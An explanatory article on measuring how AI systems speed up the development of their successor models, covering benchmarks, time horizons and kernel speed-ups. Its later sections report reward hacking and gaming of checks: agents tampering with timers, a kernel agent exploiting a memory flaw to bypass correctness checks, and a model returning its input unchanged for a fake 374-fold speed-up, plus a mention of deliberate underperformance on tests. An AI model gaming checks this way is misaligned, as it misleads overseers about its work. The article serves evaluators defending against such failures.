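# How to detect AI contributions that only pay off in the next model generation

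## Why today's benchmarks can miss an AI system's effect on its successors

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. A model may write training code, generate training data, rewrite the programs that run on the chips or propose an experiment, and the results go into a newer, stronger model. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures what one finished model can do, not how much it contributes to its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the direct evidence is inside the companies.

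Faster AI development can produce dangerous capabilities sooner without also speeding up the safety research and laws needed to deal with them, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Companies and governments therefore need to know early, ideally before the stronger model exists, whether development is speeding up. Some laboratories have tied formal safety thresholds to such a speed-up.

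### How laboratories make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. *AI research work* means everything that goes into making a better one: ideas, data, code, experiments, training runs and their analysis. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) uses interviews with eight researchers to sort the daily tasks into six areas, ranging from forming hypotheses, through designing, running and analysing experiments, to communicating and studying other people's work.

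Testing a change to a model, such as a different mix of training text, would cost too much at full size, so researchers train a *proxy model*, a small model used only to show how the change would affect a large one. For comparison, they also run an *ablation*, which means training again with one change removed to measure its effect. The computing power used for these tests is called *experiment compute*, which excludes the power used for the final training run or for serving users.

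If the change helps, the team usually repeats the test on larger models, because some gains fade as models grow. If the gain holds, the change goes into the recipe for the next large model, along with the other changes the laboratory has adopted since the last one. Once the laboratory finalizes the recipe, it begins the main training run, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data, for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Post-training then turns the resulting model into a usable system, partly by showing it good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. The laboratory then tests and releases the model, often after staff have worked with it for some time.

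AI outputs can contribute to every stage of model development. Chan and colleagues point to an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Coding agents write and debug the experiments, and models generate some of the data. AI can also look for patterns across finished runs. Chan and colleagues found little data on how much AI helps with monitoring large training runs. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing which goals to pursue.

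How soon an AI system's output helps depends on which stage of training uses it. A fix that stops a training job from crashing helps the run already under way. New problems for reinforcement learning can go into the next round of post-training, while a better mix of text for the main training run can't be used until the next one starts.

### Why the contributor's own score does not move

On 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models. The agent had found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This made an important kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1% (Google DeepMind, 2025).

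The faster kernel did not improve the Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve, because their training was over and a kernel doesn't change a finished model's parameters. The saving could help only a *successor model*, meaning a later model whose training uses the outputs of the system under evaluation. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model had started its main run in June, trained for three months, and then needed three more for post-training and testing. Its first public scores would have appeared in December, at least seven months after AlphaEvolve found the improvement. That interval is the *contribution lag*, the time between an AI system producing something useful and the effect appearing in a successor's measured ability. Even in December, nobody could have separated the effect of a 1% saving from that of everything else that had changed between the two models.

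The last part of the lag, between a model's completion and its release, affects only outsiders, but it can change what they conclude. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with progress jumping once and then continuing at its old rate. Adding the company's recent unreleased models makes that reading untenable, in Mowshowitz's view, and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

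### How small gains multiply

Researchers put very different improvements on one scale by asking how much training compute each of them saves. A *compute multiplier* is the factor by which an improvement stretches training compute. If the multiplier is 1.2, the old method would need 20% more compute for the same result. The saving of 1% in Gemini's training time corresponds to 1/0.99, or about 1.01, if one counts compute as time on the same chips. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers in use:

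effective compute = training compute × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra treats this product as a measure of overall capability in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Ten improvements that each raise effective compute by 5% multiply to 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, so the new model performs as if it had been trained with 63% more compute, on the same chips and in the same time. In a laboratory whose effective compute grows tenfold a year, one 5% gain equals about eight days of ordinary progress, which is easily lost in the noise of a benchmark. All ten equal about eleven weeks. If AI found four of the improvements and people found six, AI contributed a factor of 1.05⁴, or about 1.22, and people contributed a factor of about 1.34.

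This arithmetic assumes that the improvements are independent and keep their value at full scale. Two changes that remove the same waste will together give less than the product of their multipliers. A multiplier can also depend heavily on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

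Two more terms describe speed and are easy to confuse. *Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers get the same work done with AI than without it. The *acceleration factor* is the current pace of capability progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. Uplift should normally be larger, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and some progress comes from buying more chips. Cotra estimates, with a wide margin of error, that doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic today would take a labour uplift of about ten.

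An acceleration factor means little without its baseline. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. AP (2026) summarised the finding as development around twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra and Mowshowitz also give a headline figure of two, but they describe different baselines. Cotra compares the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it, whereas Mowshowitz gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and adds a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

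### Three causes of a flat score

A laboratory may use AI heavily in its research and still see little change in its benchmark scores or in how fast they rise. The AI may be contributing nothing, or its contribution may be hidden in one or more of three ways.

A benchmark may be saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in real software projects, went from the low single digits to saturation in two years. The highest achievable score is often below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. Tests of longer tasks have the same problem. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, had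 a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near the upper limit of METR's tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

If two models tie on an old test but the newer model scores higher on a harder one, the old test was saturated and could no longer distinguish them. Harder tests take a lot of specialists' time. For example, two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks take 3,200 hours. A *capabilities index* makes saturation less of a problem by fitting one score per model from many benchmarks, so that hard tests still separate the models after easy ones no longer do. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index called ECI, and Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI.

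A gain may also not have reached a trained model yet. Harder tasks won't reveal it then, because the improvement exists only in a code repository or a data set. The evaluator has to compare the date the laboratory adopted the change with the date it finalized the recipe for its latest model. If adoption came later, a pair of proxy models, one trained with the change and one without, can show whether the change produces a gain. If the two perform equally well, and they are large enough to show an effect of the expected size, the change probably has no value.

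The hardest case to recognise is an offset, in which AI's contribution makes up for slower growth in some other input. For example, a laboratory might quadruple its training compute in one year and find new compute multipliers worth a factor of three, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. The next year chips are scarce and training compute only triples, but with AI's help the new multipliers are worth a factor of four. Effective compute grows twelvefold again, so the scores show no change of pace, although growth would have been only ninefold if the multipliers had stayed at three.

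The input that slows may be something other than chips. Cotra points out that each new compute multiplier tends to take more work to find than the last, so some of the extra labour only maintains the old pace. Bottlenecks inside the organisation can absorb more of that labour. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to rise less than those counts. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

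To detect an offset, an evaluator has to track each source of growth separately: training compute, experiment compute, research staff and new multipliers. If the yield of multipliers rises while growth in one of the other inputs slows, that would suggest an offset. The evaluator would still have to show that AI caused the rise in yield.

### What an evaluator has to find out

An evaluator needs to determine, in order, whether the system can do AI research, whether it is doing that research in practice, and whether the next model is better because of it.

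Evaluators should first assess whether a system is able to contribute, since without that ability there is no contribution to detect. They should assess this task by task, because a system that would make a poor researcher overall can still be very good at rewriting kernels. A capable system may still go unused for lack of access or trust. Research benchmarks also mostly test AI working alone, whereas people and AI work together in laboratories. Five of the eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 suggested measuring the productivity of people with AI tools instead of testing autonomous agents.

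Heavy use of an AI system need not improve the next model. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of API errors (failures in the interface customers' programs use to reach the model) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Most of its value probably went to customers, with little effect on the training of any later Claude.

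The hardest part is showing that a successor improved because of the earlier system. Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, when AI was already doing much of the company's coding. But in November 2026, nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's models had shown a similar doubling in their rate of improvement in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. That speed-up came with reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's may have come from the same technique a year later. A faster trend fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

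Measures also differ in timing. A *leading indicator* moves before successor models improve, and a *lagging indicator* moves only afterwards. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), orders its measures roughly this way, from inputs such as agent usage and researchers' time to a capabilities index. Lagging indicators are closer to what one wants to know, but they come late. In May, METR (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

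Chan and colleagues list fourteen possible metrics and recommend combining them because none tracks automation or its effects perfectly. The table orders the main methods roughly from leading to lagging indicators.

| Method | Question it addresses | Earliest useful answer | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks, as in Kinniment and colleagues | Can the system do the work? | As soon as the system runs | Leading |
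| A laboratory's records of AI use, as at OpenAI | Is it doing the work? | Within weeks of first use | Leading |
| Uplift studies of researchers with and without AI | Is it doing the work, and how much time does it save? | Weeks to months into use | Leading |
| Timing faster kernels and tools | Will the next model be cheaper or better because of it? | Days after the output exists | Leading |
| Training proxy models on AI-made data, recipes and ideas | Will the next model be better because of it? | Days to weeks after the output exists | Leading |
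| Calculating progress from labour uplift, as Cotra does in reverse | How much better should the next models be because of it? | Once an uplift estimate exists | Leading |
| Looking for a bend in the capability trend | Are new models improving faster, for whatever reason? | After several successor models | Lagging |
| Tracing gains in a finished model by ablation and records | Is the new model better because of it? | After the successor's training | Lagging |
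| An assessment with inside access, as by METR | All three | When enough of the other evidence exists | Both |

Outsiders can run research tests on any model they can use, and they can plot the public scores. Nearly everything else in the table needs the laboratory's cooperation. Even then, the public may see little of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

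## Testing whether a model can do AI research work

An evaluator can test whether a system can do AI research work by giving it a research task, a computer, some starting code and a deadline. The system usually works without human help. After the deadline, a program or a panel of people scores what it has produced.

### How to build a test

The task should resemble something AI researchers do, fit on affordable hardware and have no published solution that the model could have memorised. Most test designers choose programming. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. One practical reason, which METR researcher David Rein gives in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), is that a program can check whether code works but not whether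 a piece of fiction is good. AI companies also concentrate on programming when they train models, and Rein accepts that a test of programming alone can therefore overstate what a model can do elsewhere.

The evaluator then sets limits on time and computing power. An AI agent can write code in a minute that would take a person an hour, but a training run on the same chips takes equally long for both. If the limits allow only a few slow runs, scores depend more on choosing those runs well. If they allow many quick runs, scores depend more on trying many things, which favours the AI.

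For a human baseline, people with relevant expertise attempt the same task under the same limits. METR times the successful attempts and takes their geometric mean, so that one slow person doesn't dominate the result. If three people finish in 4, 6 and 16 hours, the ordinary average is 8.7 hours and the geometric mean is 7.3. This method leaves out people who failed, although their failure is also evidence that the task is hard.

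The model needs a *harness*, the software through which it runs commands, edits files and sees the results. A harness that loses the record of earlier steps, or lacks a tool that every human participant had, lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the model.

The last step is to choose a scoring rule. A pass mark is simple, but it gives the same result to a model that barely passes and one that does far better. A continuous score, such as a program's running time, shows how far apart they are.

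### One task from start to score

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, is a set of seven research engineering tasks. In one that Rein describes, the agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words and word fragments inside the model, so scrambling them matches each word with the numbers for a different one. The agent has to repair the model without knowing the original order. It can search the numbers for traces of that order, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further until it works with the new order. Machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently well.

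Scoring starts from the repaired model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word fragment in ordinary web text. RE-Bench subtracts 1.5, a rough estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach, and takes the logarithm. It then rescales the result so that the scrambled model scores 0 and a reference solution by the task's designers scores 1:

score = [log(L₀ − 1.5) − log(L − 1.5)] / [log(L₀ − 1.5) − log(L₁ − 1.5)]

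Here L₀ is the loss of the scrambled model, L₁ that of the reference solution and L that of the agent's repaired model. Suppose L₀ is 8.9 and L₁ is 3.15. An agent that reduces the loss to 5.0 has closed 68% of the gap in loss but scores only 0.5, because the logarithm gives more weight to the last and hardest improvements. An agent that reaches 3.73 scores 0.8.

An agent that beats the reference solution scores above 1. But a repair can hardly make the model much better than it was before the damage, so scores on this task soon reach a ceiling. A task such as making a program faster usually leaves more room for improvement.

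### RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench

For the human baseline on RE-Bench, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the people scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents of 2024 gained less from extra time than people did, so which group scored higher depended on the time allowed. METR later added the tasks to the larger suite from which it calculates time horizons. They were among the longest tasks in the suite, but the best models now have time horizons longer than these tasks.

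OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. An agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal based on where its entry would have placed among the human entries. The best agent in the original study won a medal in about 17% of the competitions. In PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without access to their code. The best agent initially scored 21%.

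Neither test can now put much of an upper limit on a model's research ability. Both use problems that people have already solved, and some of the solutions are public and may be in the training data. A good score on PaperBench shows that an agent can carry out someone else's idea, but not that it can find a new one. Among newer benchmarks, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends reproduction to other sciences, while *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents open research problems. *ARE-bench* (2026) draws on real researchers' sessions and workspaces, which should bring it closer to how people and AI work together in a laboratory.

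### From scores to time horizons

Scores on different benchmarks have no common unit, so it is hard to compare a 2020 model with a 2026 one. METR's time horizon provides a unit by placing tasks of very different lengths on one scale. The original suite combined RE-Bench with a set of software tasks called HCAST and 66 shorter tasks. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, which GPT-2 could do in 2019. Writing a short script to process a table takes minutes, and attacking a modified version of an old hashing algorithm takes hours.

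METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *k* at 1 and a horizon of eight hours, a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that one can hand the model a day's work and rely on getting it back finished.

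The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that timing only people who can do a task hides part of its difficulty. Solving a simple differential equation may take someone who knows how no longer than multiplying two numbers by hand, but far fewer people can do it. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure as far as possible. Models already answer questions that very few people can, but they still fail at long chains of ordinary steps. METR measures task length in human time to capture that weakness, though Rein called this part of the reasoning speculative.

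*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. It mostly does, but difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who saw rapid progress in that range could mistake a quirk of the scale for faster AI development.

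### METR's capability update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's original suite was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Most of its tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A revision in January, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, but this helped only briefly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks, which left too few harder ones to establish the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The completion times for many of the longest tasks were also guessed rather than measured.

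The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. Rein gave a doubling time of seven months for the previous five or six years, or a little more than threefold per year.

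*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the January revision, had already found that time horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the companies' compute spending. The November figure does not show that slowdown yet.

The rate of growth is much better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from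 about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

Cotra's forecasts also show that a single horizon is weak evidence. In January, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecasts much too conservative, but in November METR reported 27 hours, close to the original guess. The tasks had changed in between, so this isn't a clean test of the forecast.

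METR also compared models with skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat the people. This is strong evidence that AI can do much of the engineering in AI research, but weaker evidence about how models compare with specialists at a frontier laboratory, who know their own code and may have spent years on one kind of kernel.

The results are less favourable on tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, a form of AI research work, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's own assessment is milder, rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task and models of a year earlier "clearly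 below the bar". On either account, METR would still not simply adopt the models' designs. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ratings like these have no natural unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Judgement may also lag behind coding, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to show.

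### Choosing tasks that predict value to a successor

A general test suite measures how capable a model is overall. To predict whether the model could improve the next one, an evaluator should favour tasks that resemble the parts of AI research that produce improvements.

Open-ended optimisation is the easiest kind of AI research work to test. In a typical example from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants have eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The task has no correct answer and no maximum score, so a stronger participant can keep scoring higher. A faster script is also the kind of gain a laboratory wants. However, the starting code should already be well tuned, because removing obvious waste from a bad script is little evidence that a model could improve a laboratory's own code.

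Testing whether a model can choose good experiments takes more preparation. Suppose a laboratory has already tried 20 changes on proxy models and found that three helped. The evaluator gives the agent descriptions of all 20, without the results, and lets it pick five to test. Five random picks would include 0.75 useful changes on average. If the agent picks two useful changes, it has found as many as about 13 random picks would on average, which would save eight experiments' worth of compute. One result could be luck, so the evaluator needs many sets of changes, and should ask experienced researchers to make the same choices for comparison. The laboratory must also keep the results out of the model's training data.

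Research tasks with fast feedback are easier for AI than much real research. An agent that can see its score may try two hundred variants and keep the best one, but nobody can do that with a training run that takes weeks. An evaluator can remove this advantage by hiding the score until the end or allowing only a few scored attempts. RE-Bench has one task of this kind, in which the agent uses small training runs to choose settings for a larger one that it cannot try. Running the same task with and without a visible score shows how much an agent's success depends on trial and error.

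### When a suite runs out

Anthropic used its models' scores on internal tests of AI research tasks, such as speeding up kernels and training small models faster, to argue that the models could not yet automate research. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of most of these tests, so the scores could no longer support that argument. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, all of whom said Claude could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works only remotely.

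The survey had one advantage over the suites: it covered a whole job instead of isolated tasks. But 16 employees judging their own company's product are a narrow basis for a safety decision. A yes-or-no answer also gives no early warning, because it stays "no" even as the model gets closer to being able to do the job.

At the present pace, a new benchmark would need much longer tasks than the 16 hours to five days that *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a commentary from the spring, called for. Suppose a suite takes six months to build and should stay useful for a year after that. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold over those 18 months, from 27 hours to more than 860. The suite would therefore need tasks that take a person more than 860 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Timing people on fifty 32-hour tasks could already cost over a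 million dollars, so timing them on tasks that long is hardly practical.

One cheaper change is to raise the required success rate from 50% to 80% or more, which makes old tasks informative again if models still sometimes fail them. Another, for tasks with a continuous score, is to drop the pass mark and compare how much better each model does, or how much money it needs to reach the same result. Unsolved research problems don't need an answer key, but each works only once because its solution may enter later models' training data. Testing several models on the same new problems at the same time avoids this.

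A saturated suite still sets a lower limit on what a model can do, but evidence for an upper limit has to come from outside the suite, for example from the model's actual work in a laboratory.

### How to read a high score and a low one

A high score shows that a model can do the tested work under the test's conditions. The evaluator should read the logs before accepting the score, because an agent asked to make a program faster can tamper with the timer instead. Even a genuine high score is not evidence that anyone used the model for AI research or that it affected the next model.

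High test scores do not carry over fully to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original suite. Real work comes with unstated requirements and colleagues' preferences, which test designers usually remove so that they can score the result.

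A low score is harder to interpret, because the test may have caused it. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and a poor harness can prevent that. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement engineers saw between April and December 2025 came from the Claude Code and Codex harnesses, which METR did not test, rather than from better models. If so, METR's scores for that period understated what engineers could already do with AI. An evaluator should therefore use the harness that a laboratory's own researchers use, or a better one. On one kernel task, Anthropic more than doubled the speed-up it got from Opus 4.6 by switching from its standard harness to an experimental one.

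A test with too small a budget also underestimates what a model can do. If an agent's score is still rising when time or money runs out, that score is only a lower limit on its ability, and the evaluator should keep doubling the budget until the gains stop. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test.

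## Measuring what faster kernels and better tools are worth to the next training run

Tests estimate what an AI system could contribute, but once it has produced something, an evaluator can measure the product itself. A faster kernel is the easiest product to measure because its main value is the chip time it saves.

Most kernels run a single operation, such as adding two lists of numbers or multiplying two large matrices. Some fuse several operations so that the chip doesn't have to store and reload the results in between. Training a model runs the same kernels over and over, so faster kernels act like extra compute.

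### From one kernel to the whole training run

The evaluator first runs the old and new kernels on the same inputs and checks that the outputs match, apart from small rounding differences. The evaluator then times both on the kind of chip the laboratory trains on, with inputs like those in real training. A profiler, a program that records how long the chip spends on each kernel, then gives the kernel's share of total training time. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that starts with a profile like this, so that it works on the kernels that take the most time.

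The last step combines the speed-up with the share. Suppose training takes time *T*, the kernel accounts for a share *p* of it, and the new version is *s* times as fast. Everything else still takes (1 − *p*)*T*, while the kernel's part falls from *pT* to *pT*/*s*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a kernel takes up 10% of training time (*p*) and becomes 1.3 times as fast (*s*), the new total is 0.9 + 0.077 = 0.977 of the old one. Training therefore runs about 2.4% faster, a compute multiplier of 1.024. Even if the kernel took no time, training would run only 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as fast, a gain of about 11%. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law.

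AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is enough to estimate the kernel's original share of that time. If the share is *p* and the kernel becomes *s* times as fast, the fraction of training time saved is *p*(1 − 1/*s*). With *s* at 1.23, the bracket is 0.187, so *p* is 0.01/0.187, or about 5%. This estimate is rough because any cut from 0.5% to 1.5% would round to 1%, which puts the share between about 3% and 8%.

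Google DeepMind also reported a speed-up of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the step in which a transformer relates each word to the others. It didn't report the effect on training time, so outsiders can't calculate what that gain was worth to Gemini. The third result is a scheduling rule, found by AlphaEvolve, that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This figure needs no formula, but Google uses those machines for much besides AI, and only the part that goes to training or experiments helps a successor model.

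The formula assumes that time saved in the kernel shortens the whole run. In a large cluster, chips exchange data while they compute, and a chip that finishes its kernel early may have to wait for the others. The evaluator should therefore also time complete training steps with each version of the kernel.

### What AI-written kernels have achieved

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models 250 pieces of code written in PyTorch, the standard library for building AI models, and asked for faster versions. The tasks range from single operations to whole model designs. The metric, fast_*p*, is the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is both correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch, for a chosen value of *p*. The best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks. On the benchmark's middle level, success rose from 36% to 72% when a model could revise its code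 after seeing errors and timings.

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published the same month, showed how much the first result depended on effort. METR removed 45 flawed tasks, added 14 based on recent models, and built an agent that made up to 300 attempts per task. The average speed-up was 2.01 times when METR took the best kernel from any model, compared with 1.05 times for the original KernelBench agents. With the cheapest good model, optimising a task paid for itself after about 27 hours of running the code on one chip.

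These kernels would still have done little for a frontier laboratory. The agents started from plain PyTorch code, worked on a single chip, and sped up only inference (running a finished model). METR judged none of the kernels to be as sophisticated as the best open-source ones, and employees of several laboratories privately agreed that the work was far below the standard of their own.

By 2026, kernels written by agents were competing with expert code. *AutoKernel* cites CUDA Agent, which beat PyTorch's compiler on every task in KernelBench's first two levels and on 92% of the third. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), general-purpose coding agents used about 1.9 billion tokens, or word fragments, to produce state-of-the-art kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip, with no hand-written kernel code. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), agents with some human help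 produced kernels 1.12 to 29.68 times as fast as those in FlashInfer, an expert-written library, but agents working entirely alone produced slower ones.

Gains over the best existing code are much smaller. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (November 2026), an agent wrote FlashAttention kernels for two generations of Nvidia chips. The kernels ran 1.10 and 1.07 times as fast as the fastest available alternatives, though on the newer chip Nvidia's own library was still faster for some important workloads. If a kernel takes 10% of training time, making it 1.07 times as fast speeds up training by only 0.7%.

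These were also forward kernels, which compute a model's output. Training needs a backward pass as well, to work out how to adjust the parameters. A faster forward kernel can still help a successor during reinforcement learning, when the model generates large numbers of attempts.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports larger gains on Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip, where AI-written code for selected parts of an open-weight model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' versions. The chip was new, so the experts probably had less time to tune their code than Nvidia's engineers have had on Nvidia's chips.

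### How reported speed-ups have failed

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its chips. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, according to Import AI (2025). The paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on the 186 tasks the agent had improved, and 50 times or more on a few operations. Outsiders then ran the code, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Sakana acknowledged that the agent had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels bypass the correctness check. The company apologised and began revising its results.

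Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit of this kind. The evaluation program computes the correct answer and then releases the memory that held it. A kernel that does nothing may receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. To catch this, the evaluator can overwrite the memory with junk before the new kernel runs.

Other kernels seem faster than they are because the timer misses some of their work. A chip can run several queues of work at once, and a timer that tracks only one may stop before the others have finished. METR threw out 17 solutions that used extra queues because it couldn't time them reliably. Stopping the timer only once the whole chip is idle fixes this. The evaluator can also divide the number of operations the task requires by the chip's maximum rate to estimate the minimum time. A kernel that finishes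 sooner either skips some of the work or uses a method that needs fewer operations, and reading the code will show which.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applied such a review to Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the review started with the fastest kernel marked correct. If that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch's own routines, the review rejected it and checked the next fastest.

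Even a kernel that doesn't cheat can look fast because the code it is compared with is slow. By default, PyTorch multiplies matrices at full 32-bit precision. A single setting lets it use much faster circuits at slightly lower precision, and people who care about speed normally switch it on. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switched it on for the baseline and added stricter correctness tests. The average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The models had only five attempts per task and no feedback, so agents in 2026 could do better than this.

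PyTorch is often too easy a baseline. One kernel in *AdaExplore* (2026) ran 18 times as fast as PyTorch's version but took 6.5 times as long as an expert's. AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of a large model at the payments company Klarna, a far larger gain than on Gemini, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Klarna's code had probably been tuned much less beforehand. To estimate a new kernel's value to a successor model, the evaluator has to compare it with the code the laboratory would otherwise have used, run at its best settings.

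Unrealistic inputs cause a third kind of failure. KernelBench fills its test inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1. One task is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so it changes nothing on these inputs. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input shape and then returned the input unchanged, for an apparent 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues catch such shortcuts with hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

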